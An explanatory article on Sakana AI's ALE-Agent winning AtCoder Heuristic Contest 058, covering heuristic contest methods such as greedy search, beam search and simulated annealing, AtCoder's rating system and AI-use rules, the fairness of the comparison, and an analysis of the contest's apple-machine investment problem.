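# Sakana AI's ALE-Agent and its win in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058

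## What is a heuristic programming contest?

ALE-Agent is an AI system that writes computer programs for optimization problems. On 14 December 2025 it won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, a four-hour online programming contest with 804 human participants. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that built the system, announced the result in January 2026 as the first known case of an AI agent winning a major optimization contest in real time.

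In a heuristic programming contest, everyone writes a program for the same hard problem, and the program that finds the best solutions wins. A heuristic is a method that tends to find good solutions but is not guaranteed to find the best one. The AtCoder Heuristic Contest (AHC) is among the largest series of this kind. Its organiser, AtCoder, is a Tokyo company founded in 2012 that runs a programming contest site and helps employers recruit and assess software engineers.

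David Ha, Ren Ito and Llion Jones founded Sakana AI, a research and development company, in 2023. A funding round in 2025 valued it at about $2.6 billion, according to Mint's *Google invests in Sakana AI to boost Gemini’s presence in Japan*. By November 2026 it was considering a stock market listing, as *Sakana AI Eyeing Japan, U.S. IPO in Autumn 2027* (2026) reported.

ALE-Agent is a language-model agent. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. In an agent, a surrounding program called the scaffold runs the model in a loop. The scaffold gives the model a task, runs the code the model writes, returns the results and prompts it for another attempt.

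### Exact answers and open-ended scores

Most programming contests have problems with exact answers. A task might ask for the shortest path between two points in a network, and the judge's computer compares each program's output with the known answer. The challenge is to write a program that is both correct and fast. AtCoder describes limits of two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory for such tasks, which are tight enough that an obvious but slow method fails. Submissions are judged only as right or wrong, so a right one cannot be improved.

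Score-based contests use problems whose best solution is too hard to find in practice. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) classes the International Olympiad in Informatics as an exact contest and the AHC as a score-based one. The paper, by staff of Sakana AI and AtCoder, turns past AHC problems into a test for AI systems. Many AHC problems are NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case exactly in reasonable time. AtCoder's *Introduction to Heuristics Contest* tells beginners that its regular contests usually ask for the optimal solution, while a heuristic contest asks for as good a solution as contestants can find.

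One example is the delivery problem from AtCoder's sixth heuristic contest, AHC006 (AtCoder, 2021). The map is a square, 800 units on each side, with an office in the middle. There are 1,000 orders, each with a restaurant and a customer at random places. A program must choose exactly 50 orders and print a route that starts and ends at the office and visits each chosen restaurant before its customer. The courier can carry any number of meals at once. Distance is measured only along horizontal and vertical lines, as on a street grid.

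A route of length L earns 100,000,000 / (1000 + L) points, rounded to a whole number. A route of length 9,000 earns 10,000 points, and one of length 4,000 earns 20,000. The judge runs each program on 100 maps and adds up the points. If a program produces an invalid route or exceeds the time limit on any map, its total score is zero.

The program has two seconds per map, far too little time to check every possible route. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* puts the number of combinations at roughly 10^200. A direct count is higher. There are about 10^85 ways to choose the 50 orders and, for each choice, about 10^143 permissible sequences of the 100 stops, which makes about 10^228 routes. Whoever finds the shortest routes in the time allowed wins, but it is generally not known how close those routes are to the shortest possible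 ones.

### How an AtCoder Heuristic Contest runs

Each AHC has one new problem, which contestants first see when the contest opens. They have hours or days to write and submit a program. AtCoder runs it on inputs that the contestants have never seen, and the program must do all its searching within a time limit of 2 to 10 seconds per input. It must work on any input that the problem's random generator might produce.

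Under the rules of AHC057, the contest just before ALE-Agent's win, contestants must work alone and may use any programming language that AtCoder supports. They can resubmit without penalty after a five-minute wait. (The wait was 30 minutes in the first contest of the series, according to AtCoder.) After each submission, contestants see their score on a hidden set of 50 to 300 test cases and their place on a live leaderboard. They can also see everyone else's scores, which some use to guess what approach a rival has found, according to Imajuku and colleagues.

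Contestants do most of their work without submitting to the judge. AtCoder gives them an input generator, so they can test a program on as many cases as they like, and a visualizer that draws what the program did. For the delivery problem, the visualizer draws the route on the map, which makes a pointless detour much easier to spot than it would be in a list of coordinates.

The series has two formats. Short contests last about four hours, and the leaderboard at the end is usually the final result. Long contests last one to two weeks; AHC054, for instance, ran from 19 to 29 September 2025 (AtCoder, 2025). After a long contest, AtCoder runs the submitted programs again on a larger set of new inputs, so that programs don't rank too high just because they happen to suit the provisional inputs. According to Imajuku and colleagues, a fairly standard method is sometimes enough in a short contest,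 while success in a long contest often depends on deeper trial and revision. The details of the particular problem matter a great deal in both formats.

A typical contest draws about 1,000 entrants, some of whom do optimization work for a living. AtCoder had held 49 rated contests by May 2025, and more than 6,000 people had taken part in the previous two years. Companies sponsor many of the contests. The electronics maker Kyocera sponsored the delivery problem, and the railway company JR West was a sponsor of AHC064. *AtCoder Heuristic Contest 064 Announcement* (atcoder_official, 2026) presents that contest as a qualifier for AtCoder's 2027 world finals.

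### Building a solution: greedy method and beam search

The simplest way to get a decent solution is the greedy method, which builds the solution step by step, taking whatever looks best at the time. For the delivery problem, a greedy program with 50 orders already chosen could start at the office and always drive to the nearest stop that the rules allow. Such a program is easy to write and runs fast. But it never looks ahead, so it may leave a few remote customers until the end and then have to cross the whole map to reach them.

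In *AtCoder Heuristic First-step Vol.2*, a course for AHC beginners, Eita Aoki illustrates this problem with a two-step example. The four possible first moves, A, B, C and D, score 3, 5, 2 and 4. The greedy method takes B, and the best second move after B brings the total to 10. Starting with D, the second-best first move, can bring the total to 11, but the greedy method misses this because it picks B without considering the second move.

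Beam search repairs some of this by keeping several partial solutions alive:

1. Start with an empty solution.
2. Extend every partial solution that is still alive by every possible next move.
3. Score all the results and keep the best W of them, where W is the beam width.
4. Repeat until the solutions are complete, then output the best.

With a width of 2, the search keeps both B and D after the first move. It then examines all eight continuations and finds the one worth 11. A width of 1 would be the same as the greedy method. Beam search can still miss the best solution, because it permanently discards partial solutions that rank just below the cut at any step, even if one of them would have led to the best result.

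The running time of a beam search grows in proportion to the beam's width. De Giovanni's *Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization* sets the width by dividing the available time by the number of steps, the number of moves per step and the time each evaluation takes. For a problem with 365 steps, 26 moves per step, a two-second limit and one microsecond per evaluation, this gives a width of about 210.

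### Changing a solution: local optima and simulated annealing

The other family of methods starts from a complete solution and repeatedly changes it. The set of changes the search can make in one step is called its neighbourhood. *AtCoder Heuristic First-step Vol.1* (takumi152, 2025) works out a neighbourhood for the delivery problem. The restaurants and customers cannot move, so if the program has already chosen its 50 orders, it can change only the sequence of stops. One step might move a single stop to another place in the route.

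The simplest search of this type is hill climbing. The program makes a small random change, keeps it if the score improves, undoes it if the score gets worse, and repeats until time runs out. But the search gets stuck, and a tiny version of the delivery problem shows how.

Suppose the courier must choose two orders out of four. Two are due east of the office, with the restaurants 200 units away and the customers 300 units away. The other two are due west, with the restaurants at 150 and the customers at 250. Serving both eastern orders takes a round trip of 600, and serving both western ones takes 500. Serving one of each takes 1,100, since the courier has to go both ways. If the search starts with the eastern pair and exchanges one order at a time, every exchange gives a mixed pair and a route of 1,100, so hill climbing rejects them all and stays at 600 however long it runs. The eastern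 pair is a local optimum, meaning that no single allowed change improves it, though a better solution exists.

One remedy is to use a larger neighbourhood. If the search can exchange both orders at once, it can go from 600 to 500 in one step. But a larger neighbourhood contains many more candidates, and most of them are bad. A route of 100 stops has 4,950 pairs to exchange and 161,700 groups of three to rearrange.

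Simulated annealing, the second remedy, sometimes accepts a change for the worse. Let the score be minus the length of the route, so that higher is better, and let D be the new score minus the old one. The rule is then:

- If D is zero or more, keep the change.
- If D is below zero, keep it with probability exp(D/T), and otherwise undo it.

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and T is the temperature, a number that the program lowers over time. takumi152 lowers it from 1,000 to 10 along a smooth curve that passes through 100 halfway through the run. These temperatures give the following chances of keeping a worse route.

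| Change for the worse | T = 1,000 (start) | T = 100 (half time) | T = 10 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = −10 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| D = −100 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| D = −500 | 61% | 0.7% | practically zero |

To leave the eastern pair, the courier has to take a step with D = −500. At the start of the run, the search accepts that step more than half the time, and one more exchange then leads from the mixed pair to the western pair and a route of 500. By the end, it almost never accepts the step. The search therefore moves between very different plans early on and makes small improvements at the end. If the temperature is too low from the start, the method behaves like hill climbing, and if it is still high at the end, the search keeps leaving good solutions for worse ones.

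A faster program can also try more changes. In two seconds, it can try two million changes if each takes one microsecond, but only 200,000 if each takes ten. Contestants therefore spend a good part of their time making the score calculation faster.

Which family works better depends on the problem. Aoki compares them on a scheduling exercise in which the program must choose one of 26 types of contest to hold on each of 365 days. How much users enjoy a contest depends on its type and the day, and they grow unhappy about any type that hasn't been held for a long time. A simple greedy program scored 62.6 million points and a simple beam search 116.8 million. Aoki's improved beam search reached 126.1 million and Aoki's simulated annealing 128.2 million. The winner of the original contest used annealing and scored 126.0 million, slightly less than Aoki's improved beam search, so the quality of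 the implementation can matter as much as the choice of method.

Annealing suits this exercise because a program can change any day without breaking the rest of the schedule. Aoki gives AHC021 as a counterexample. In that contest, a program sorts numbered balls by swapping neighbours. Each swap depends on where the earlier swaps left the balls, so changing an early one can spoil everything after it. Building the sequence from the start is therefore safer.

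### Performance and rating

Raw scores mean little outside their own contest, since scores may be in the thousands for one problem and in the billions for the next. AtCoder therefore converts each result into a number it calls performance, which usually lies between 0 and 3500. The conversion uses only the contestant's rank and the strength of the field, so the margin of victory has no effect.

The method resembles the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated D points above the opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). This gives 0.76 for a lead of 200 points and 0.91 for a lead of 400. A contest with 1,000 entrants has no pairwise games, so its ranking must be converted into something like a score before the formula applies, as *An Elo-based Rating System for Topcoder* (2019) explains for another contest site. A contestant's performance is roughly the strength at which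 they would expect to finish at exactly the rank they achieved. Suppose a contestant faces four opponents who all have a strength of 1200, and one of them finishes ahead. The contestant's performance is then the strength at which each opponent had a one in four chance of finishing ahead, which is about 1390 under the chess formula. AtCoder uses different constants, but the idea is similar.

Imajuku and colleagues report that human contestants averaged a performance of 1260 and reached 2000 in 8.5 percent of contests. AtCoder's colour bands range from gray (below 400) to red (2800 and above).

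A person's rating combines their performances over many contests. AtCoder announced at the start of the series that the best performances would count rather than the average, and that a bad contest would never lower a rating. *AHC rating calculation* (siman-man, 2023) gives a short program for the formula used at that time. The program turns each performance into a decreasing series that starts with the performance itself and continues with the performance minus 502, the performance minus 796, and so on. It then pools the series from all contests, sorts the numbers from highest to lowest and takes a weighted average, with each weight 0.827 times the one before. A single contest yields a rating 1,000 points below its performance, and further good results close that gap.

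This formula can rate a risk-taker above a steady contestant who has a better average. For example, a steady contestant who gets 1600 in all four contests has a rating of about 1270. A contestant who tries a daring idea each time, getting 800 in the three contests where it fails and 2400 in the one where it works, averages only 1200 but has a rating of about 1430.

According to Imajuku and colleagues, the rating system works this way to stop people from submitting only when they expect to place well, and to encourage high-risk, high-reward strategies. In a heuristic contest, an unusual approach may take most of the available time and still do worse than the standard one. A rating that punished such failures would push contestants towards safe methods.

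AtCoder has since changed the formula. In *AHC アンケート* (2024), a survey of contestants, it wrote that old results had come to count too much. Since 2025, each performance has counted for less as time passes, whether or not the contestant keeps competing. AtCoder also gave that year's short contests half the weight of long ones, according to its *AHC's New Rating System*. Taking part in a contest still does not lower a rating.

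Imajuku and colleagues recommend evaluating AI systems by average performance rather than rating, because a single exceptional result can raise a system's rating well above its usual level.

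## What happened in the contest, and on what terms did the agent compete?

ALE-Agent won AHC058 with a score less than 0.1% above the best human score. AtCoder gave it special permission to take part, and it worked in a way that AtCoder's rules prohibited for everyone else.

### The four hours

ALGO ARTIS, a company that employs optimization specialists, hosted the contest. Contestants had to write a program that plans upgrades for apple-producing machines, and for the machines that build those machines, to end up with as many apples as possible.

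The agent submitted nothing for the first two hours. Its first submission then took first place on the live leaderboard, according to Sakana AI. The contestant yosupo drew level, and the two stayed close for a while. About two and a half hours into the contest, the agent retook first place and kept it until the end.

Because of the late start, the other contestants could not see the agent's progress on the leaderboard for half of the contest.

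*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) reports the final scores. The paper is about a different AI method, which was later tried on the same problem.

| Place | Contestant | Score | Behind the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ALE-Agent | 848,373,282 | |
| 2 | yosupo | 847,674,723 | 0.08% |
| 3 | human | 846,938,871 | 0.17% |
| 4 | human | 846,350,877 | 0.24% |
| 5 | human | 845,489,747 | 0.34% |
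| 6 | human | 845,324,831 | 0.36% |

The agent won by 698,559 points. That margin was slightly smaller than the 735,852 points between Yosupo and the next person, so the agent was first in a leading group rather than far ahead of everyone else.

Scores were also close further down the rankings. Hiroomi Nochide of ALGO ARTIS, who wrote the problem and is itigo on AtCoder, published sample programs on the day of the contest, with the place each would have earned. In the official commentary, itigo's *AHC 058 解説* (2025), a program scoring 0.6 percent less than the agent's would have placed 12th, and one scoring 2.4 percent less would have placed 46th.

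The leaderboard at the end of AHC058 seems to have been final, as is usual in short contests. AtCoder announced no further tests for AHC057 or AHC059, the contests just before and after it.

The ranking in AHC058 is therefore based on the same hidden inputs that contestants' programs were scored on during the contest. Anyone who submits several versions of a program learns which version suits those inputs. This would matter little if the lead were 5 percent, but it was 0.08 percent, so it is hard to say how much of it came from the better program and how much from the inputs. A second round of tests on different inputs might have put yosupo first.

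### What "first" means

Sakana AI claims this was the first known win by an AI agent in a major optimization programming contest in real time, and nearly every word of that claim limits its scope.

"Optimization" excludes contests with exact answers. "Known" allows for an earlier, undisclosed win by an AI agent. "Major" is the vaguest word, because Sakana AI gives no threshold for it. The best earlier result the company mentions is an OpenAI system's second place in AtCoder's 2025 world championship.

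ALE-Agent competed in real time, working on a new problem during the contest with the same time limit as everyone else. Researchers more often test AI systems on past contests and work out where the systems would have placed. In such a test, the AI system ShinkaEvolve would have come second in AHC039, an earlier contest. The method in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* would have won both AHC039 and AHC058. It scored 848,414,228 in AHC058, about 41,000 points more than ALE-Agent.

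AtCoder's judge also computed those scores, so they are good evidence of the programs' quality. They are weaker evidence of what an AI system can do in a contest, because researchers working after a contest ends don't have to finish in four hours and can choose which contests to try. For AHC039, the search also started from a strong program that ALE-Agent had written.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* describes Sakana AI's result more narrowly, as the first AI victory in an AHC. This claim is easier to check because it does not depend on what counts as a major contest.

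Some press coverage went well beyond the announcement. The headline of Aliyeva's *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* (2026), published by the news site Azernews on 9 January, misdescribes AHC058, which was a regular contest in a series that anyone can enter. AtCoder's world championship, the AtCoder World Tour Finals, is a separate event with about a dozen invited contestants. No AI system won its heuristic division until OpenAI's did in July 2026, as Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reported.

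Aliyeva also writes that the agent beat 804 professional programmers. Some entrants in these contests do work on optimization for a living, but many don't. The simplest program in itigo's commentary is a short greedy method that scores 454,913,997, little more than half the winning score. It would have placed 680th, so about 125 entrants did no better. Some of them were probably beginners, and others may have submitted something early and stopped. The agent led for the last hour and a half and won by a small margin, though Aliyeva calls the victory decisive and says the two leaders were neck and neck until the final stage.

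It is not quite certain whether the 804 includes the agent. Sakana AI refers to 804 human participants in the text of its announcement but only to "804 Participants" in the heading. The agent did occupy a place in the ranking. Only three people scored more than itigo's best sample program (846,332,397), yet itigo ranks it fifth. If the 804 counts everyone on the leaderboard, it includes the agent and 803 people.

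### What AtCoder allowed people to do

The human contestants had to work alone, but they could use AI for much of the work under rules that AtCoder (2025) had published on 16 June.

| Use of AI | Under the 2025 rules |
|---|---|
| Translating the problem, looking up an algorithm, asking for ideas | Allowed |
| Describing a program in words and having the AI write it | Allowed |
| Sending a prompt again by hand because the code had a bug | Allowed |
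| Giving one prompt to an agent such as Claude Code, which then works through several steps | Allowed, unless the agent itself runs test cases and also generates or selects among several programs |
| Running a script that sends a prompt 100 times and keeps the best-scoring program | Forbidden |

The ban covered only generative AI, so contestants could still automate their tests and use tools such as Optuna, which tries many settings for a program's numerical parameters. AtCoder reasoned that in that case a person has designed the strategy and the computer only explores it. When a script collects a hundred programs from a language model and keeps the best, the person has also delegated the design.

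AtCoder said it drew the line there because it wanted the AHC to remain a competition between people and feared a "pay-to-win" contest in which results depend on money or computing power. It cited recent research in which automatic generation and selection had proved extremely strong in short contests, where people have little time for trial and error by hand. AtCoder did not name the research, but Imajuku and colleagues, some of them AtCoder staff, published their work on ALE-Bench and ALE-Agent the same month.

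The rules took effect with AHC049 and applied to both short and long contests. AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* (2025) calls them a preventive measure and says most earlier uses of AI in the series would not have broken them.

AtCoder was much stricter in its contests with exact answers. Its Beginner and Regular Contests already had rules against generative AI, and in October 2025, two months before AHC058, it revised those rules and extended them to its Grand Contests. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) forbids all generative AI except for translating the problem statement with a prescribed prompt, and it also restricts internet searches. The AHC058 standings therefore compare a fully automated system with people who could use AI within limits, and yosupo and the others may have done so.

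### What AtCoder allowed the agent to do

ALE-Agent generates many programs at once, tests them, and uses the results to write better ones, which is the practice AtCoder had forbidden. During the four hours of AHC058, the agent called its two language models 4,773 times, about once every three seconds.

Sakana AI entered the agent in AHC047 with AtCoder's consent in May 2025, a month before the rules existed, and reported that it came 21st. After June, the agent kept competing under an exemption from the rules.

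The usual five-minute wait between submissions would have made little difference to the agent. Starting halfway through the four-hour contest, it could have made about 24 submissions, compared with about 48 for a person who submitted from the first minute. But the wait applies only to AtCoder's judge, and contestants can run tests on their own machines at any time. A person usually works on one program at a time, while the agent could develop many in parallel and submit only the most promising.

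Sakana AI describes the agent as working autonomously during the contest, but does not say whether a person started the run, monitored it or approved the submissions. It says one likely reason for the agent's success was the expert knowledge its staff had built into the system beforehand. This seems a minor objection to the win, since human contestants also use what they have learned from earlier contests.

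### Was the comparison fair?

ALE-Agent and the human contestants did not compete on equal terms. Six months before AHC058, AtCoder had predicted that automatic generation and selection would be especially strong in short contests like this one. A human contestant who had built a copy of ALE-Agent and paid for the computation would have broken the rules by using it. The result therefore doesn't show how yosupo, who came within 0.08 percent of the agent's score, would have done with the same equipment.

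Contestants must work alone, which makes the imbalance larger, since the agent combined OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and ran attempts in parallel. Nochide, whose comments Sakana AI published with its announcement, called the overwhelming number of trials an advantage that humans do not have.

Still, a large number of trials is not enough by itself to win such a contest. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* reports the best result from 25,600 separate programs that gpt-oss-120b, a freely available OpenAI model, wrote for AHC058. That is more than five times the number of model calls ALE-Agent made, yet the best program scored 772,429,752, about 9 percent less than ALE-Agent's and well below the score that itigo lists for 46th place. The comparison does not isolate the effect of quantity, because gpt-oss-120b is a weaker model than the two that ALE-Agent used.

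AtCoder and Sakana AI are partners and built ALE-Bench together. The partnership mattered for entry, since the agent could compete only because AtCoder made an exception for it. There was little room for favouritism in the scoring, which is automatic. The problem came from ALGO ARTIS, and Nochide had expected it to be difficult for language models because a good greedy solution seemed to require insight from experiments.

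In its defence, Sakana AI says it wanted to find out what AI can achieve alone, not to measure sporting merit. It presents the win as evidence that a well-designed agent with enough computation can match top experts on a task of several hours. The agent and the people had the same problem, deadline and judge, which is enough to test this without equal budgets. A company that needs a good production plan by the evening will care about the plan's quality and the bill, which here was about $1,300, but has no reason to care whether a lone programmer could have spent as much.

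This defence holds for the limited claim that an agent with that budget wrote a better program in four hours than any human entrant. That was new in December 2025, and the unequal terms do not undermine it. They do rule out the stronger claim that the agent was the more skilful contestant. Sakana AI comes close to making that claim when it writes that AI agents can now match or exceed top human experts, although it says in the same sentence that this depends on heavy use of computation.

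AtCoder arranged a later contest between people and AI differently. At the world championship in July 2026, OpenAI's agent competed in a declared exhibition match, and the finalists knew beforehand that they would face an AI system as a special opponent. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) offered a "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen, on top of the first prize of one million yen, to a human who beat the agent and won.

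### How AtCoder changed its rules

AtCoder asked people registering for the next contest, AHC059, to fill in a survey about its AI rules. It kept the June 2025 rules in force for the time being and still applied them to AHC066, a long contest held in 2026.

The 2025 rules became unworkable because ordinary AI products changed. The rules assumed that a contestant would have to write a script, or set up a special agent, to have AI generate, test and improve programs in a loop. By the summer of 2026, some chat services did this on their own after a single ordinary prompt, according to AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026). A contestant could break the rules without meaning to, and often could not tell what the service was doing internally.

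AtCoder first planned to ban generative AI from short contests and to allow standard chat services, including those that run tests, in long ones. On 30 July 2026 it withdrew the plan for long contests and proposed splitting them into two divisions, one without AI and one with it. Both divisions would work on the same problem and share a leaderboard, with each contestant's division marked, but each division would have its own ratings. AtCoder surveyed contestants about the proposal until 17 August.

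Even the division that allows AI would exclude ALE-Agent. In the survey, AtCoder named it as an example of the tools contestants would not be allowed to use there, which include any system built to generate, run and improve solutions automatically. AtCoder's reason was that the AHC is a contest for people to solve problems, not to build AI systems.

The decision on short contests followed in August. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) bans generative AI in principle, starting with AHC070 on 29 August 2026. Contestants may no longer use a chatbot to understand the problem, find an approach, write or debug code, or analyse their scores. They may still use prescribed prompts to translate the problem statement or to convert AtCoder's tools into another programming language. They may also use code completion, which suggests the next lines as a person types, in a few named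 products such as GitHub Copilot.

AtCoder still forbids code completion in its exact-answer contests, because a contestant can use a comment as a prompt to generate a whole piece of code. It allows code completion in short heuristic contests because they require much more code and because, in its judgment, such tools respond too quickly to reason deeply about the problem.

The concern about money had grown since 2025, when a contestant needed some technical effort to turn money into a large number of attempts. AtCoder noted that a more expensive subscription could now simply provide a better model, longer reasoning and more trials. It had also said in its survey that people using AI on expensive plans already had little room to contribute their own ideas to a conventional problem in a short contest.

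AtCoder has not yet set a date for the two divisions in long contests. It does not expect to keep tightening the rules indefinitely, because it thinks fewer and fewer people will write large amounts of code without AI. It is considering an official AI service that would give each contestant a fixed amount of credit and be the only AI allowed during a contest. Contestants would then compete partly on how well they used the AI, and could not gain an advantage by paying for more.

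## What was the problem, and how was it expected to be solved?

Contestants in AHC058 had to write a program that plays an investment game called Apple Incremental Game. Apples are spent on upgrading machines that make more apples, and the aim is to have as many apples as possible after 500 turns. The hardest decision is which of ten lines of machines should get most of the investment. The problem's writer, itigo, expected contestants to make that decision with a greedy method or beam search and then improve the details with simulated annealing.

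### The rules

The problem was based on incremental, or idle, computer games, in which a player buys generators that earn the money for more generators. itigo names Antimatter Dimensions and Revolution Idle as examples, and thought the idea might make a good contest problem with several parallel lines and a limited number of purchases.

The game works as follows:

- There are ten lines of machines, numbered from 0 to 9. Each line has four levels, from 0 to 3, which makes 40 types of machine.
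- Machines at level 0 make apples. Machines at level 1 make level-0 machines, those at level 2 make level-1 machines, and those at level 3 make level-2 machines.
- On each of the 500 turns, the program may upgrade one type of machine or pass.
- An upgrade costs apples, and the prices of different machines are very far apart.

The price of a machine also rises with each upgrade. A contestant noticed this in the visualizer and asked about it, and AtCoder confirmed in its *Clarifications* that the visualizer shows the price of the next upgrade.

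The visualizer draws the game as a table with a row for each level and a column for each line. According to AtCoder, it also has a manual mode in which a person can click a machine to upgrade it, pass with the space bar and undo a move with backspace. Contestants could therefore play a few games by hand before writing any code. The numbers get so large that the visualizer prints them in scientific notation.

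The program gets all the numbers for a game at the start and prints a complete plan, so there is no luck or hidden information. The game is hard because there are so many possible plans. With 40 upgrades and the option to pass, there are 41 choices on each of 500 turns, which gives 41^500, or about 10^806, sequences. Many are impossible because the program cannot afford the upgrades, but far too many remain to check in the two seconds it has.

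### Why the upper levels pay

Over a long game, a level-3 machine is worth far more than a machine that makes apples directly, even though it makes no apples itself and has no effect until three other levels are working.

Take a single line in which one machine is working at each level up to level x. Each turn, every machine above level 0 makes one machine of the level below, and every level-0 machine makes one apple. The number of machines at level x stays at 1. Level x − 1 gains one machine per turn, so after t turns it has about t. Level x − 2 gains about 1 machine on the first turn, 2 on the second, 3 on the third and so on, which adds up to about t²/2. Each further step down adds up the numbers from the level above, and adding up t^k/k! over the turns gives about t^(k+1)/(k+1)!. The apples come x + 1 steps below the top, so their number after t turns is about

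t^(x+1) / (x+1)!

where (x+1)! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to x + 1. For level 3 this is t⁴/24.

Counting gives the same formula. Each apple that descends from the level-3 machine takes four separate turns to produce. In the first, the level-3 machine makes a level-2 machine. In later turns, that machine makes a level-1 machine, the level-1 machine makes a level-0 machine, and the level-0 machine makes the apple. The number of such apples after t turns is the number of ways to choose 4 turns out of t, which is t(t−1)(t−2)(t−3)/24. The machines that were already working at the lower levels add a smaller number of apples.

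The table gives the exact totals, assuming that a new machine starts to work on the turn after it appears.

| Highest working level | Apples after 10 turns | After 100 turns | After 500 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| 1 | 55 | 5,050 | 125,250 |
| 2 | 175 | 166,750 | 20,833,750 |
| 3 | 385 | 4,087,975 | 2,593,864,875 |

If the number of apples grows as t⁴, a line that starts working 50 turns late in a 500-turn game has 10 percent less time but produces about 34 percent fewer apples, since 0.9⁴ is about 0.66.

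Upper-level machines lose their advantage towards the end of the game, because the machines they produce no longer have time to earn back their cost. For example, two upgrades might each cost 50 apples. Upgrade A raises production by 10 apples per turn. Upgrade B starts a level-1 machine, which adds one level-0 machine per turn, and each of those makes one apple per turn.

With r turns left, A brings in 10r apples and B brings in r(r−1)/2. After subtracting the price, the gains are:

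| Turns left | Upgrade A (more apples now) | Upgrade B (more machines) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +950 | +4,900 | B |
| 21 | +160 | +160 | either |
| 10 | +50 | −5 | A |
| 3 | −20 | −47 | pass |

A good plan therefore shifts its purchases to lower levels as the end approaches and stops buying in the last few turns. The right moment for each switch depends on the prices and on the rest of the plan. Apples are both the score and the money for further upgrades, so an upgrade that yields slightly fewer apples can be better if it yields them sooner and so allows a valuable purchase earlier.

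### Why a plan should concentrate on one line

itigo writes P for the power of a machine, which rises as the program upgrades it. The t^(x+1) formula is for the case in which every P is 1. In a simple model, P starts at 0, each upgrade adds 1, and a machine with power P makes P times as much per turn. The powers along a line then multiply. With all four levels working, the line makes roughly

A × P₀ × P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × t⁴/24

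apples, where A is the productivity of the line's apple machines and P₀ to P₃ are the powers at the four levels.

Because the powers multiply, concentrating upgrades on one line is more effective than spreading them across several. If a program spends eight upgrades on one line, two at each level, the product of the powers is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If it splits them between two equally productive lines, one at each level, each product is 1 and the total is only 2. If any level in a line has power 0, the machines above that level contribute nothing.

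Within a line, the program should spread its upgrades over the levels, because going from power 1 to power 2 doubles the output of the whole line, while going from 10 to 11 adds only 10 percent and costs more.

The program often can't afford the best line at the start. Lines with a high A make more apples but cost more, so the program has to earn apples from other lines first. Suppose it earns 10 apples per turn and the first useful upgrade in the best line costs 1,000,000. Saving for it would take 100,000 turns. But suppose an upgrade in a middling line costs 2,000 apples and raises income to 5,000 per turn. The program can buy that upgrade after 200 turns, save for another 200, and then buy the expensive one with 100 turns left.

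So a plan needs a final line, in which the program invests most of its money, and often an intermediate line that pays for it. In comments that Sakana AI published with its announcement, Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the AHC at AtCoder, describes choosing these lines as the core of the problem.

### Six solutions

In the official commentary, itigo presents six programs of increasing strength. The last column compares their scores with the 848,373,282 points that ALE-Agent scored.

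| Program | Score | Equivalent place | Behind ALE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple greedy method | 454,913,997 | 680 | 46.4% |
| Simulated annealing | 828,003,211 | 46 | 2.4% |
| Greedy method with checkpoints | 831,401,060 | 31 | 2.0% |
| Greedy method with checkpoints, then annealing | 843,057,477 | 12 | 0.63% |
| Beam search | 844,045,589 | 10 | 0.51% |
| Beam search, then annealing | 846,332,397 | 5 | 0.24% |

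The differences in apples are probably much larger than these percentages, because the points appear to depend on the logarithm of the number of apples. If points were proportional to apples, the annealing program's 2.4 percent deficit would be no more than what a line with t⁴ growth loses by starting three turns late. That seems too small for a program that, by itigo's account, has trouble reaching the productive lines. The program also adds logarithms to the score when it compares plans, which makes sense if the score is a logarithm too.

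Suppose the winning plan ends with 10^17 apples. Because the score is logarithmic, a plan that scores 2.4 percent less would end with about 3.9 × 10^16 apples, 61 percent fewer. The best of the six programs would have about 9 percent fewer apples than ALE-Agent, and yosupo about 3 percent fewer. The simple greedy method would end with little more than a billion.

Until that simplest program has bought the level-1 upgrade in line 0, it upgrades the level-0 machine with the highest A that it can afford. From then on, it buys only in line 0 and always takes the highest level it can afford. It is right to move up the levels and concentrate on one line, but it picks line 0 in every game, whatever the numbers are. It also ignores the time left, so it will buy a level-3 upgrade even three turns before the end, when the new machines cannot lead to any extra apples.

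### Why annealing gets stuck on a line

The second program uses simulated annealing on the order of purchases. It starts from a plan that buys the level-0 upgrade in line 0 on the first turn. It then makes random changes that each replace, delete or add one purchase, or swap two.

The program compares plans by their final score plus a weighted sum of logarithms, one for each turn. The weight falls over time. The extra term presumably favours plans that are already doing well in the middle of the game. Such plans are useful early in the search, before the program has found a way to spend the extra money.

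According to itigo, annealing works very well for choosing which upgrades to buy and when, but poorly for choosing which line to invest in. It cannot move from a plan built on cheap upgrades to one built on an expensive line with a higher A.

The multiplication of powers explains much of this. In a simplified example, two lines have two levels each, with A = 1 for the first line and A = 2 for the second, and all upgrades cost the same. The output of a line is roughly proportional to A × P₀ × P₁. Putting all six upgrades in one line, three at each level, gives a product of 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 for the first line and 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 for the second.

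Annealing has to get from one plan to the other by moving one upgrade at a time:

| Upgrades moved to the better line | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 |

The first move cuts output by a third, because it weakens a finished line and adds a machine to a line that does not work yet. The next two moves bring no improvement, and the fourth only restores the original output. Until then, the search can just as easily move an upgrade back. Annealing can accept an occasional bad change, but here it would have to accept one and then keep going in the same direction for several steps before output improved.

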